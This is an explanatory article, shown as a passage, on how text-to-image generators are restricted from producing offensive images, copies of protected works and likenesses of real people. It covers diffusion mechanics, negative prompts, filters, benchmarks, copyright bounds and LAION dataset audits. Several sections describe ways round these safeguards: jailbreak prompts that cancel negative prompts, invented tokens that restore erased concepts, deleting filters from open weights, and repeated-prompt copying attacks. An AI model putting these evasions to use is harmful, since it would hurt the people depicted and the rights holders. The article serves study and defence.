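# Keeping offensive images, copyrighted works and real people's likenesses out of text-to-image generators

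## How text-to-image generators work and where they can be restricted

A text-to-image generator is a program that turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. The modern kind became widely known in 2022 with DALL-E 2, Imagen and Stable Diffusion. OpenAI's release note *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that the company's products alone generate 4 billion images a week.

Developers try to stop text-to-image generators from producing three kinds of content. Offensive images show sexual, violent or hateful material. Copies reproduce protected works, whether as a near-exact duplicate of one training photograph or as a recognisable cartoon character in a new pose. Likenesses are recognisable depictions of real people, famous or private, including nonconsensual intimate imagery, which means sexual or nude pictures of someone who did not agree to them. Researchers call anything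 a generator can depict a "concept", such as nudity, a film character, a painter's style or a named actor.

### Learning from captioned images

A generator learns from pairs of images and captions, most of them from the web. The training data for NVIDIA's *NL-Diffusion-Image* (2026) includes 115 million filtered web images and another 700 million images with their alt-text, the short description that a web page attaches to a picture. For *i1*, Zeng, Luo and colleagues at Princeton (2026) combined 168 million images from twelve public collections and had another AI model write a new one-paragraph caption for each. Most developers publish less. Zeng and colleagues note that the developers of many leading open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter) don't disclose even the sources or size of their training sets, so outsiders often cannot check what went in.

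Much of the research on restricting generators uses Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) divides the model into a text encoder, an image autoencoder and a denoising network.

The text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, which are lists of numbers. In Stable Diffusion it comes from CLIP, a model that maps images and texts to comparable vectors. For each caption, CLIP's training raises the cosine similarity (a measure of how nearly two vectors point the same way) between the caption and its own image, and lowers it between the caption and all the other images (Das, Duddu and colleagues, *Espresso*, 2024). After enough pairs, a photograph of a dog and the words "a dog" have similar vectors. Filters can therefore use CLIP to compare a finished picture with the words for something forbidden.

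*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) describes the design behind Stable Diffusion. Working directly on pixels takes a lot of computing, so the design starts with an autoencoder. Its encoder compresses an image into a smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, and its decoder rebuilds the image from that grid. The space of all such grids is the latent space. If the encoder shrinks each side by a factor of 8, an image of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64 positions, which is one sixty-fourth as many positions as there were pixels.

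The denoising network does the generating, and a generator of this type is a diffusion model. During training, the software takes the latent of a real image, mixes in random noise of a strength set by a step number t, and feeds the network the noisy latent, the step number and the encoded caption. The network has to predict the noise. Its error is the squared distance between the true noise ε and the prediction:

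‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖²

Here z_t is the noisy latent, c is the encoded caption and θ denotes the network's weights, the numbers that training gradually adjusts to reduce the error. This objective does not distinguish acceptable pictures from unacceptable ones.

To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise, runs the network on the noise and the prompt, subtracts part of the noise the network predicts, and repeats. After tens or hundreds of steps, a clean latent remains, and the second half of the autoencoder turns it into pixels.

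The prompt influences the picture through cross-attention layers inside the denoising network. Each position in the latent grid yields a query vector. Each token of the prompt (a word or part of a word) yields a key vector and a value vector. Rombach and colleagues write the operation as

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

The product QKᵀ scores how well each position's query matches each token's key. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of the vectors, keeps the scores moderate, and the softmax turns each position's scores into shares that add up to one. Each position then receives an average of the tokens' values, weighted by those shares. With the prompt "woman with glasses", positions around the eyes take a much larger share from "glasses" than positions in the background do. Learned matrices produce the keys and values, and researchers who edit weights often choose these matrices because text enters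 the picture through them.

Newer models keep this outline but change the parts. According to Zeng and colleagues, most leading systems now use a transformer, the type of network behind language models, as the denoiser and train it by flow matching. In flow matching, the network predicts a velocity (roughly, which way and how fast the noisy latent should move) instead of the noise. Text encoders have moved from CLIP to the language model T5 and then to large language models, and some designs drop the separate cross-attention layers and put text and image tokens into one sequence. These changes affect efforts to restrict models because, as Kim and Qi point out, methods made for one denoising network need changes or a redesign before they work on another.

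### Guidance and negative prompts

Most diffusion generators strengthen the prompt's influence with a technique called classifier-free guidance. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced it with a small change to training: some of the time, at random, the software blanks out the label or caption. One network thereby learns to predict noise both with a description and without one. At each generation step the software obtains both predictions and combines them. Jain, Shibuya and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression*, write the rule in this form:

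guided noise = unconditional + s × (conditional − unconditional)

The number s is the guidance scale. At s = 1 the formula returns the conditional prediction unchanged, and larger values push further in whatever direction the prompt moved the prediction. (Ho and Salimans use a weight w, where s = 1 + w.)

A real latent contains thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the network predicts (0.2, 0.1) without the prompt and (0.4, 0.2) with it. The difference is (0.2, 0.1). With s = 5, the guided noise is (0.2, 0.1) + 5 × (0.2, 0.1) = (1.2, 0.6), three times the prediction with the prompt. Zeng and colleagues used values of s up to 12 in their experiments. Ho and Salimans found that stronger guidance improves individual samples but makes them less varied.

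A negative prompt uses the same formula but replaces the prediction for an empty caption with the prediction for a text describing what the user does not want. If the negative prompt is "glasses" and the network's prediction for it is (0.3, 0.5), the guided noise becomes (0.3, 0.5) + 5 × (0.1, −0.3) = (0.8, −1.0). The second number drops from 0.6 to −1.0 because the prediction for "glasses" is higher there than the prediction for the prompt, so the formula pushes the result lower. The method needs no retraining. It also applies to flow matching, for which *VSF* (2025) gives the same two formulas with velocity in place of noise.

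Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, studied when a negative prompt starts to take effect. They ran Stable Diffusion 2 for 30 steps per image and recorded the cross-attention at each step. Attention for the word "glasses" settled on the woman's head within the first four steps when the word was in the ordinary prompt, but not until the eighth when it was in the negative prompt. Their explanation is that the two predictions are combined only at the subtraction, so the negative prompt has no face to attach to until the ordinary prompt has begun to form one. After that, both predictions contain the object in the same place, and the subtraction removes it.

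A negative prompt can fail if it takes effect too late or is applied only at the start. In one case where a negative prompt removed a potted plant, attention reached the plant's location between steps four and seven. In a failed case, attention didn't reach the unwanted object's location until step eight, when the object was nearly complete, and the negative prompt changed little more than fine details. In another test, Ban and colleagues applied "glasses" as a negative prompt during the first three steps only, and glasses appeared in a picture that had none when generated without the negative prompt.

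Deliberate evasion is a worse problem, because a plain negative prompt is weakest against the users a developer most needs to stop. A jailbreak prompt draws out suppressed content without naming it, sometimes with strings of words that make no sense. Jain and colleagues worked out that if the disguised prompt leads the network to the same prediction as the negative prompt, (0.3, 0.5) in the example, then the difference is zero and the guided noise is also (0.3, 0.5), whatever the value of s. The software then follows the text it was supposed to avoid. Exact equality is the limiting case, but Jain and colleagues also measured the gap between the two predictions on a published set of jailbreak prompts and found it smaller than for ordinary prompts throughout the generation process.

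### Generators that build an image piece by piece

An autoregressive image model works more like a language model. A component called a tokenizer divides images into patches and replaces each patch with a token, an entry from a fixed codebook. The generator predicts tokens one at a time, typically row by row, using the prompt and the tokens it has already produced. The tokenizer then converts the finished sequence back into pixels. *VTBench* (2025) identifies tokenizer design as a central difficulty of this approach. Standard autoregressive models still produce lower-quality images than the leading diffusion and flow-matching models, according to *Visual Autoregressive Generation with Next Token Imagination* (2026).

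A prominent example is the image generator that OpenAI built into GPT-4o in March 2025. OpenAI described it in an addendum to the model's system card, a document that sets out a model's risks, tests and safeguards. *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) says the new generator is an autoregressive model inside ChatGPT, unlike the older DALL·E, which is a diffusion model. But the new generator may also use diffusion. *GPT-ImgEval* (2025), a paper from outside OpenAI, infers from the look of GPT-4o's images that an autoregressive model first lays out the picture as tokens and a diffusion component then renders the pixels. OpenAI's addendum doesn't mention a diffusion stage.

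NVIDIA's model mixes the two approaches. It represents a 1024 by 1024 pixel image as 4,096 tokens, but it starts from a grid of hidden tokens and fills in many at a time. The company's sample code does this in 64 rounds, while a purely autoregressive model would need thousands of predictions in a row. Mixtures like this complicate restriction because a method that alters noise predictions must be adapted to work on a model that predicts tokens.

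Generators of either type can also edit a picture that the user supplies, which adds a risk that text prompts alone do not carry. From text, a model can produce a true likeness only of people whose appearance it learned in training, which in practice favours those with many captioned pictures on the web. Private people have some protection because the model has never linked their names to their faces. An uploaded photograph removes this protection by supplying the face, whether or not it was in the training data. OpenAI listed the transformation of uploaded images first among the new capabilities that brought new risks, and warned that without controls the generator could alter photographs in ways that harm the people in them. At launch, the company did not allow any edits to realistic photographs of children.

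### Five places to intervene

Training adjusts a generator's weights only to improve its predictions, and whatever the model learns about nudity or a cartoon character is spread over weights that it also uses for skin, cloth, outlines and much else. A developer therefore has no list of concepts from which to delete one, and attempts at removal vary widely. Of the 26 representative methods that Kim and Qi tabulate, some change the text encoder, some the cross-attention layers, some the rest of the denoising network, and some no weights at all. Banning a word is not enough either, since jailbreak prompts can produce a concept without naming it.

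Developers instead apply restrictions at several points between the training data and the finished image. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes most of the safeguards that would apply if a user uploaded a colleague's photograph to ChatGPT and asked for a version without clothes.

The earliest restriction was applied to the **training data**, long before the request. OpenAI runs classifiers over its data to reduce personal information and explicit material, which should give the model fewer examples to draw on when someone asks for a nude body. This filtering doesn't block the colleague's face, because the user supplies it in the uploaded image.

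After the main training, a developer can change the **weights**. One way is concept erasure, such as a short round of further training that makes the model treat "Van Gogh" in a prompt as "artist". Another is to train the model to answer a forbidden request with a harmless picture. OpenAI did this for the "thinking" mode of an earlier release, according to its *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0.

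Checks on the **prompt** come next. A language model compares the request with OpenAI's policy and can refuse it before the image generator starts. A second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, then examines the text and the photograph together. An office portrait and an instruction to change what someone is wearing can each be harmless alone but harmful in combination.

If the request passes, a developer can still steer the image away from unwanted content during the **generation steps**, with a fixed negative prompt or a more selective form of safety guidance. OpenAI does not describe any such steering in the card for Images 2.5.

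Finally, the safety model inspects the **finished image** and blocks it if it breaks the policy. Stable Diffusion 1.4 already had an output filter, which showed a replacement image when it detected an unacceptable concept.

Das and colleagues favour filters because a filter doesn't change the generator and so can't degrade its other images, whereas methods that change the weights trade off effective removal against the quality of other images. However, the generator behind the filter can still make the forbidden image, and how much this matters depends on who controls the filter.

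### When the weights are public

Users of a hosted model send requests to the developer's computers and receive only what the developer lets through, while users of an open-weight model download the file and run it themselves. NVIDIA offers *Nemotron Labs Diffusion Image* both ways. In the online demonstration, safety filters check the prompt and the picture, and users cannot turn them off. On the download page, NVIDIA advises users to add their own content filtering, abuse monitoring and access controls. This advice is useful to a company building a product, but it doesn't stop someone who wants to make forbidden pictures.

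| Place | What the developer does | What a user with the weights can do |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Leaves out unwanted images | Cannot switch this off, but can train the model further on the missing images |
| Weights | Alters the trained model so that it no longer depicts a concept | Cannot switch this off, but can retrain the model or search for inputs that bring the concept back |
| Prompt | Checks the text and any uploaded image | Delete the check |
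| Generation steps | Steers away from unwanted content | Delete the steering |
| Finished image | Checks the picture before showing it | Delete the check |

Restrictions in the training data and the weights therefore remain when the model file is copied, though a determined user can attack them too. Das and colleagues describe an attack in which someone with access to the model's internals adds an invented word to the text encoder's vocabulary and tunes its vector until an edited model produces the removed concept again. Edits confined to the text encoder look especially easy to undo. Kim and Qi see an advantage in being able to move a cleaned CLIP encoder to any other generator that relies on CLIP, but the same interchangeability should let a user put the original encoder back.

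## What makes an image unacceptable

No single rule about what to exclude covers offensive images, copyrighted works and real people's likenesses. A picture offends some viewers and not others, and the same viewer may accept it in a history book but not in a children's app. A likeness can wrong the person shown if they did not consent to it, or if someone uses it to deceive. Copyright infringement depends on how closely a picture resembles the protected parts of an earlier work, and on whether its maker copied them. A filter that examines only the finished image has little information about its audience, its use, the consent of the person shown or whether its maker copied an earlier work.

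### Disagreement about offensive images

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, measured how much people disagree about which images are harmful. They recruited 637 raters in 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities. The raters judged 1,000 pairs, each made up of a prompt and the image a generator had made from it. Of these pairs, 300 were sexually explicit, 250 were violent and 450 showed bias, a label that included hate and stereotypes. Each rater saw about 50 pairs and scored each one twice on a five-point scale from "not at all harmful" to "completely harmful", once for the harm they felt themselves and once for the harm other people might feel. The dataset, DIVE, holds about 32,000 responses.

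Agreement was low, with an inter-rater reliability of 0.24, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. But Rastogi and colleagues had favored pairs that people already disagreed about. The images came from a public challenge whose entrants submitted pictures they considered unsafe, and five raters trained in a safety policy had already judged each one. The researchers prioritized pairs on which the entrant and the five raters split three against three. The 0.24 therefore describes agreement on contested images and doesn't estimate agreement on a generator's ordinary output.

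The raters' backgrounds explained a little of the disagreement. On personal harm, a Black rater gave a higher score than a White rater with probability 0.57, and a woman gave a higher score than a man with probability 0.55, where 0.5 means no difference. The probability for the youngest and oldest age bands was 0.503, a difference that is statistically significant in a sample this large but too small to matter. The probabilities for ethnicity and gender fell to 0.53 and 0.52 when raters judged the harm to others.

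Small average differences can still change verdicts. Developers often ask three to five people to score an image and average the results. Rastogi and colleagues simulated this with random panels of five. Panels made up entirely of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters would each probably flag 24 to 28 bias pairs (5% to 6%) that panels drawn from everyone else would pass.

The trained policy raters called 24% of all the pairs unsafe, while two automatic classifiers, ShieldGemma and LlavaGuard, put the share at 25% and 34%. But all three agreed that a pair was unsafe in only 9% of cases. They also missed many of the bias pairs that the diverse raters judged unsafe, though how many depends on where one draws the line between safe and unsafe on the five-point scale. A survey can show who objects to an image and how strongly, but a developer still has to decide how many objections, or whose, are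 enough to block it.

One response is to let users or communities decide for themselves what is unacceptable. Rastogi and colleagues favour models that people can steer towards different views of safety. In a simple test of this idea, they asked a small Gemma model to score the pairs as a member of a particular demographic group would. The rank correlation with that group's actual scores was 0.23, against 0.02 when the model received no demographic information. A correlation of 0.23 is still weak, though larger models may do better. Even a perfect prediction of a group's average would describe many of its members badly, because people within each group disagree so much. Letting each user choose a setting directly would avoid this problem.

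Personal settings make sense for offensive images, because the viewer is the one offended, but they don't help when an image harms someone else. A user's willingness to see nude pictures of a colleague doesn't override the colleague's objection.

### How two benchmarks divide the harms

Researchers who test generators need a fixed list of harms. *T2ISafety* (Li, Shi et al., 2025) and *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) both draw on AI companies' usage policies but sort the same pictures differently.

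| | Li and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the list | 3 domains, 12 tasks, 44 categories | 6 categories, 14 subcategories |
| Sexual images | Toxicity | Pornography, explicit or borderline |
| Hateful images | Toxicity | No category of their own |
| Public figures | Privacy: politicians, celebrities, entrepreneurs, intellectuals | Political content: political figures |
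| Characters and logos | Privacy: copyright and trademark infringement | Copyright |
| Private people | Privacy: identity documents only | No category |

A picture of a famous cartoon character counts as a privacy problem in one list and a copyright problem in the other. A picture of a president counts as either a privacy problem or a political one. Neither list has a category for an ordinary person's face, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they left deepfakes (realistic fakes of real people or events) largely unexplored.

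The labels also don't show the kind of disagreement that DIVE recorded. For T2ISafety, two annotators judged each image, a third joined if they differed, and the majority decision became the label. Having one label per image is convenient for training a classifier.

A filter that blocks one category of unacceptable image can miss others, as tests by Zhang and colleagues on Stable Diffusion 1.4 show. They generated two images for each risky prompt and counted the prompt as successful if either contained the forbidden content. Without a filter, 98% of the explicit prompts succeeded. A filter built to detect sexual images cut this to 17%, but it barely changed the rate for cartoon characters (82.6% to 82.3%) or political figures (91.4% to 91.2%), and the rate for logos stayed at 73.7%. Another image filter, Q16, had the opposite strengths among offensive images. It cut the rate for weapons and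 conflict from 85% to 37% but left 83% of the explicit prompts successful.

The best single filter was a list of forbidden words, which reduced logos to 2% and characters to 3%. These figures overstate how well the method works, because Zhang and colleagues wrote the list to fit the categories in their own test, and an attack that replaces forbidden words with invented ones got past it in several categories. Their benchmark also contains only risky prompts, so a filter that refused every request would earn a perfect score. According to *InGuard* (2026), most such benchmarks have the same gap, and their labels record which risks a prompt carries and how often it produces them, but not how severe they are.

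Generators themselves can be just as uneven across categories. Zhang and colleagues found that the open-weight model PixArt-α produced forbidden images for 21% of explicit prompts and 83% of prompts about political figures. Using other prompts and a different automatic judge, Li and colleagues rated 96% of the model's outputs for sexual prompts as safe, but only 26% of those for prompts about public figures. Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers have concentrated on preventing pornography. However, the two kinds of failure differ because explicit images are visibly objectionable, while a scene with a recognisable politician may be as unobjectionable as someone standing at a lectern.

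### Likeness, consent and use

The same image can be acceptable or unacceptable depending on how it is used and whether the person shown agreed to it. A realistic generated picture of a well-known actor in a hospital bed wrongs nobody if the actor agreed to it for a film poster, but if a stranger posts it as news of an accident, it deceives the public and may hurt the actor and the actor's family. For nude images, consent distinguishes a picture that an adult performer commissioned from nonconsensual intimate imagery. Software can detect nudity and can sometimes match a face to a name, but it cannot determine from the image alone whether the person consented.

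A developer can ask for evidence of consent from outside the image, for instance by having people verify their identity before the generator will depict them. Otherwise it has to use a cruder rule, such as refusing all nude images of real people. Such a rule protects people who would not have consented, but it also turns away some who would have.

Whether a person in an image is recognizable depends on the viewer. A moderator probably won't recognize a schoolteacher whom everyone at the school would know. This makes private people harder to protect with a filter than celebrities, whose faces a developer can put on a list.

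### What copyright protects

Copyright does little to protect the person in a picture. Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues (2023) explain in *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* that copyright leaves anyone free to use a person's appearance. Two photographs of the same person will look alike because of the face, and that similarity is not infringement. But a photographer may own the original composition, the lighting and the choice of exposure.

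Under United States law, a copyright holder who alleges copying has to prove that the defendant had access to the work and made something substantially similar to its original and protected parts. Courts have no exact measure of substantial similarity, and the tests vary between regions. The federal appeals court for the western states, for example, asks whether an ordinary, reasonable audience would find the works substantially similar in their "total concept and feel" (Cohen, 2025, *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*).

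Copyright protects a particular expression, but not ideas, facts or methods. In one case that Elkin-Koren and colleagues describe, a playwright sued a film studio that had used her story of a quarrel between a Jewish and an Irish father whose children marry. She lost because the court found the shared plot too general for anyone to own.

For the same reason, style is generally unprotected. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) explain in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* that a generated image influenced by an artist's collected works, but not by any single piece, does not violate copyright. A new picture of a wheat field in a living painter's style can therefore be lawful even if the painter objects, and a developer that refuses such requests is going beyond what copyright law requires. A cartoon character's design, however, can itself be protected expression, whatever the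 pose.

Even close copying can be lawful. Under the American doctrine of fair use, courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the original, the amount taken and the effect on the market for the original. The rap group 2 Live Crew took much of the lyrics and sound of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman", and the Supreme Court accepted their version as a parody.

Whether an image is acceptable can depend on facts outside the picture, as two portraits by Andy Warhol show. The photographer Lynn Goldsmith had allowed Warhol to use her photograph of the musician Prince as an "artistic reference" for a single illustration, but he made sixteen pictures from it. The licensed illustration and one of the other portraits show the same face, from the same photograph, in different colours. A viewer could not tell from the images which one Goldsmith had agreed to.

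Another picture just like them would not infringe if its maker had never seen the photograph or anything derived from it, because the maker would have copied nothing. The Supreme Court made this point in 1991, in a passage that Vyas and colleagues quote, with the example of two poets who know nothing of each other and compose identical poems, both of which count as original. This argument is seldom available for a generated image, because the generator's training images may well include the work or something made from it.

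### A mathematical limit on copying

Vyas and colleagues built a formal condition on the idea that resemblance without access is innocent. They compare the generator with a "safe" model, one trained without the protected work in question. A generator is k-near access-free if, for every prompt x, every possible image y and every protected work C in the training data,

p(y | x) ≤ 2ᵏ · safe_C(y | x)

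Here p(y | x) is the probability that the generator produces image y from prompt x, and safe_C(y | x) is the probability that the model trained without C does so. Summing the inequality over all images substantially similar to C gives the same limit on the probability of producing any of them.

Suppose the safe model would produce a lookalike of some photograph once in a billion attempts. With k = 10, the factor 2ᵏ is 1,024, so the generator may produce a lookalike at most about once in a million attempts. With k = 20, the limit is about once in a thousand. With k = 30, the limit exceeds 1, the highest possible probability, so the condition no longer guarantees anything.

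Training a separate safe model for each of millions of works is out of the question. Vyas and colleagues get by with two. They split the training data into two parts so that each protected work appears in only one of them, and train a model on each part, q₁ and q₂. For any given work, at least one of these models has never seen it and can serve as the safe model. The two are then combined into a generator by taking the smaller of their probabilities for each image:

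p(y | x) = min{q₁(y | x), q₂(y | x)} / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of all the smaller probabilities, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one. If only one model has memorised an image, the other model gives it a low probability, and taking the minimum keeps that low value.

In an extreme case, q₁ produces a memorised photograph A half of the time, and q₂ produces a memorised photograph B half of the time. The rest of the time, both draw from the same distribution of ordinary pictures. The minimum for A is zero because q₂ never produces it, and the minimum for B is zero because q₁ never produces it. Only the ordinary pictures remain, with a total weight of one half, so Z = 0.5 and dividing by Z doubles their probabilities. The combined generator therefore never produces either photograph.

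The general bound follows from the same arithmetic. The minimum is never larger than q₁ or q₂, so the generator gives any image at most 1/Z times the probability that either model gives it. Z in turn equals 1 minus the total variation distance, TV, which is 0 when two models behave identically and 1 when they have no outputs in common. For each prompt, therefore,

k ≤ −log₂(1 − TV(q₁, q₂))

In the example, TV is 0.5 and k is 1, so no image is more than twice as likely as it would be from the safe model.

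Computing this minimum over all possible images is difficult for large models, so Vyas and colleagues also give a version that works by rejection. An ordinary model, which may have trained on everything, generates an image. The software discards the image and tries again if the ordinary model was more than 2ᵏ times as likely to produce it as either q₁ or q₂ was. This is an output filter that uses only probabilities, without any analysis of what the picture shows. The guarantee weakens as the filter rejects more images. If it rejects half of them, the effective k rises by 1.

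The method assumes that the developer has separated the works properly. A photograph that hundreds of websites have reposted, or a character that thousands of fans have drawn, will end up in both parts unless the developer finds and groups the versions. Both models then learn it, and taking the minimum preserves it. Vyas and colleagues extend the method to works that appear several times by splitting the data into more parts, but the developer still needs to know the maximum number of appearances.

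### The objection from copyright law

Elkin-Koren and colleagues argue that no bound of this kind can replace copyright law, because it is too lenient in some cases and too strict in others. Their example of leniency is Warhol's portraits of Prince, which were based on a photograph by Goldsmith. A generator trained on the portraits could learn her protected expression from them and infringe her copyright without ever having access to the photograph. A safe model that excluded only the photograph would learn the same expression, so the bound would allow the copy.

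The limit is strict because it also blocks uses that the law permits. A model that was not trained on a work is very unlikely to produce a recognisable parody of it, so a limit based on that model suppresses the parody along with the copy. Elkin-Koren and colleagues show that it is not enough to design a safe model that is trained on the work but learns only the lawful uses, because the condition has to hold for every protected work at once. If the safe model for an unrelated painting does not draw on the parodied work, it also makes the parody improbable, and the generator must suppress the parody even though it takes nothing from the painting. The researchers would prefer to use such measures to help courts assess how original the elements of a work are.

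Cohen accepts that copyright does not reduce to mathematics but thinks this objection overlooks the purpose of a definition, which is to prevent infringement. A condition that is too strict can still do that, although it also rules out some lawful pictures, while one that is too lenient allows infringement. On this view, the Prince example is the serious problem and the lost parody is tolerable, though an artist who makes parodies might think the opposite.

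Cohen does concede a different legal point, which the researchers Katherine Lee, A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann raised. Someone who copied a work cannot defend themselves by proving that they would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else. Once a generator has produced an image substantially similar to a work it trained on, a calculation about a safe model does not change the fact that the generator had access to that work. Near access-freeness can help only by making such images rare.

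### Cohen's critique and repair

Satisfying the definition does not always make copies rare. Cohen proved that a generator can satisfy it and still let users copy its training data exactly. The proofs exploit two gaps in the definition, which does not account for prompts that depend on the copied work or for users who send many prompts.

For the first, imagine a training method that stores each work under a description of its unprotected ideas. When a user types one of these descriptions, q₁ returns the stored work every time. The other model, q₂, has never seen the work but has a small chance of producing any image, say one in a billion for this one. The minimum is then zero for every other image and one in a billion for the work. Dividing by Z, which is also one in a billion, turns that chance into a certainty, so the algorithm meant to prevent copying gives a verbatim copy to a user who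 typed nothing protected. The theorem of Vyas and colleagues still holds, because k for this prompt is about 30, which makes the limit too loose to rule out the copy.

The second gap remains even if k is small for every prompt, because the limit applies to one output at a time. Cohen's proof uses a toy model that answers each numbered prompt with a 0 or a 1. The safe model picks either answer with equal probability. The trained model slightly favours the true value of the corresponding bit in its training data, and with k = 0.1 it can be right 53.6% of the time. A user who repeats every prompt often enough and takes the majority answer for each one recovers the whole training set.

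No real generator is built like either of these. They prove that the definition permits copying but don't measure how often a product copies, and Cohen expects near access-freeness to give useful protection in many natural settings. Some experimental evidence does support the worry. Cohen cites VA3, an attack on image generators that repeated a work's original caption and kept the closest result, which raised the chance of a copy from 0.4% to 13.6%. The tested algorithm differed somewhat from the one Vyas and colleagues had analysed.

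Cohen's repair covers everything a user does with the model, however many prompts that takes. It borrows from clean-room design, in which engineers who have never seen a rival's product build a compatible one from a description of its functions. In Cohen's version, the user keeps all her knowledge and habits but works with a model trained without a certain work or anything derived from it. She is blameless at level β if, whichever work is removed, her chance of producing something substantially similar to an excluded work is at most β. A training method gives clean-room protection if every user who is blameless at this level has at most a chance κ of copying any protected work with the real model. The guarantee does not cover someone who sets out to copy a picture, because she would succeed in the clean room too.

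Cohen proved that differentially private training can provide this. Such training adds randomness so that including or leaving out any single item changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. The dataset also has to be "golden", which means that at most one item in it derives from any given protected work. If δ is negligible, the guarantee is

κ = (e^ε · N + 1) · β

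where N is the number of protected works to which the dataset gives access. With ε = 5 and N = 200,000, the multiplier is about 30 million. A user whose clean-room risk is one in a billion is then sure only that her real risk is below about 3%. Cohen calls the result mostly theoretical for this reason, and suggests that the dependence on N is far too pessimistic, since a realistic bird is never going to resemble the Cat in the Hat.

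The golden dataset deals with the Prince portraits because Goldsmith's photograph and everything Warhol made from it could contribute only one item in total. But people must first decide which pictures derive from which, and what counts as substantially similar. Once they have, the mathematics can establish how the risk of copying depends on the data and the training method. Cohen thinks a golden dataset of tens of thousands of items is feasible but expensive, and that one large enough to train a general model from scratch is hopeless. Smaller sets could still be used to train an existing model further, although the guarantee would not cover works that model had already learned.

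Nobody, including the user, can check whether a user is blameless. Cohen believes that careful people can avoid imitating works they know, but admits "I don't have a good answer" for why. The proposed rule for damages therefore does not depend on the user's conduct. The provider would pay if the copied work appeared too often in the training data, which experts for both sides could establish by examining the data.

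## Changing the training data

Cohen's proposal depends on experts examining a provider's training data, which outsiders can rarely do. The main exception is LAION-5B, a list of 5.86 billion links to web images, each with its alt-text. The non-profit LAION compiled it from pages archived by Common Crawl, which copies public websites. According to *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026), Stability AI trained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion on LAION data. Audits of LAION's datasets are therefore good evidence about the models of 2022 and 2023, but weaker evidence about those of 2026, whose developers may have used other data.

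### What auditors found in LAION's datasets

The most serious finding concerns child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, searched LAION-5B for it at the Stanford Internet Observatory. According to the AI Incident Database, he started with links that LAION's own classifier had marked as unsafe and sent them to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool that reduces an image to a fingerprint, or hash, and compares it with those of known abuse images. The observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reports that the researchers never looked at the pictures and that the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed matches where it could.

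Thiel then looked for images that resembled the matches. MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* reports that 27 matches in one segment of the dataset led to 2,773 similar entries. About 1,954 of those images were still online, and PhotoDNA recognised 88 more. The whole search found 3,226 suspected cases, and outside organisations validated 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*.

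LAION withdrew the dataset at once and published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. LAION (2024) reports that it compared its entries with 16.2 million hashes from two child-protection organisations and with a further list from Thiel. It removed 2,236 links, including Thiel's 1,008. LAION calls 2,236 an upper limit, since many of the links were probably dead, and rejects estimates of many thousands. However, the figure is an upper limit only for material that those organisations already knew about, because hash lists don't include abuse images that nobody has reported.

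Cleaning the list doesn't delete copies of the images that people downloaded before December 2023, or change models already trained on them. The Stanford report recommended withdrawing such models where feasible. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) mentions that Runway, a partner of Stability AI, had recently removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

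Other auditors found legal material whose subjects would probably not want it in a training set. LAION-5B contained photographs of Brazilian and Australian children, many labelled with names, ages and locations, according to *A Privacy by Design Framework for Large Language Model-Based Applications for Children* (2026). The campaign group Human Rights Watch gave LAION 399 links to pictures of children, and LAION removed those it found in its data, although it could confirm private information in only some of them. LAION-400M, an earlier dataset, contained pregnancy ultrasounds, which a filter for nudity or violence is not designed to remove. *Privacy in Image Datasets* (2026) describes software that extracts names, places, dates and phone numbers from the text on these ultrasounds.

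Such a filter can also miss hateful captions. In *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) ran a hate-speech detector over 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from the larger LAION-2B-en. It marked up to about 0.6% of the LAION-400M captions and 0.7% of the LAION-2B-en captions as hateful, and some of these remained even after strict filtering by LAION's image-based safety score. Fortune (2023) reported that Google built its Imagen generator on a LAION dataset but kept the generator from the public in 2022 because an audit had found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes.

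How much a filter removes depends on where its user sets the threshold. LAION gives each image a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be unsafe. One version of Re-LAION-5B removes 65 million entries whose images score above 0.95 and whose captions contain suspicious words. A stricter version cuts at 0.45, which removes 176 million entries, or 3%, including most explicit images. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) used a threshold of 0.2 on another LAION collection to train a fast generator, and still kept more than 90% of the images. The researchers note that they had to choose the threshold themselves because developers usually don't publish theirs.

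### OpenAI's filter and its side effect

Audits can show what material a model was trained on, but measuring the effect of that material requires training the same model with and without it. OpenAI made this comparison in 2022 while preparing DALL·E 2 and described the work in a post on its training data.

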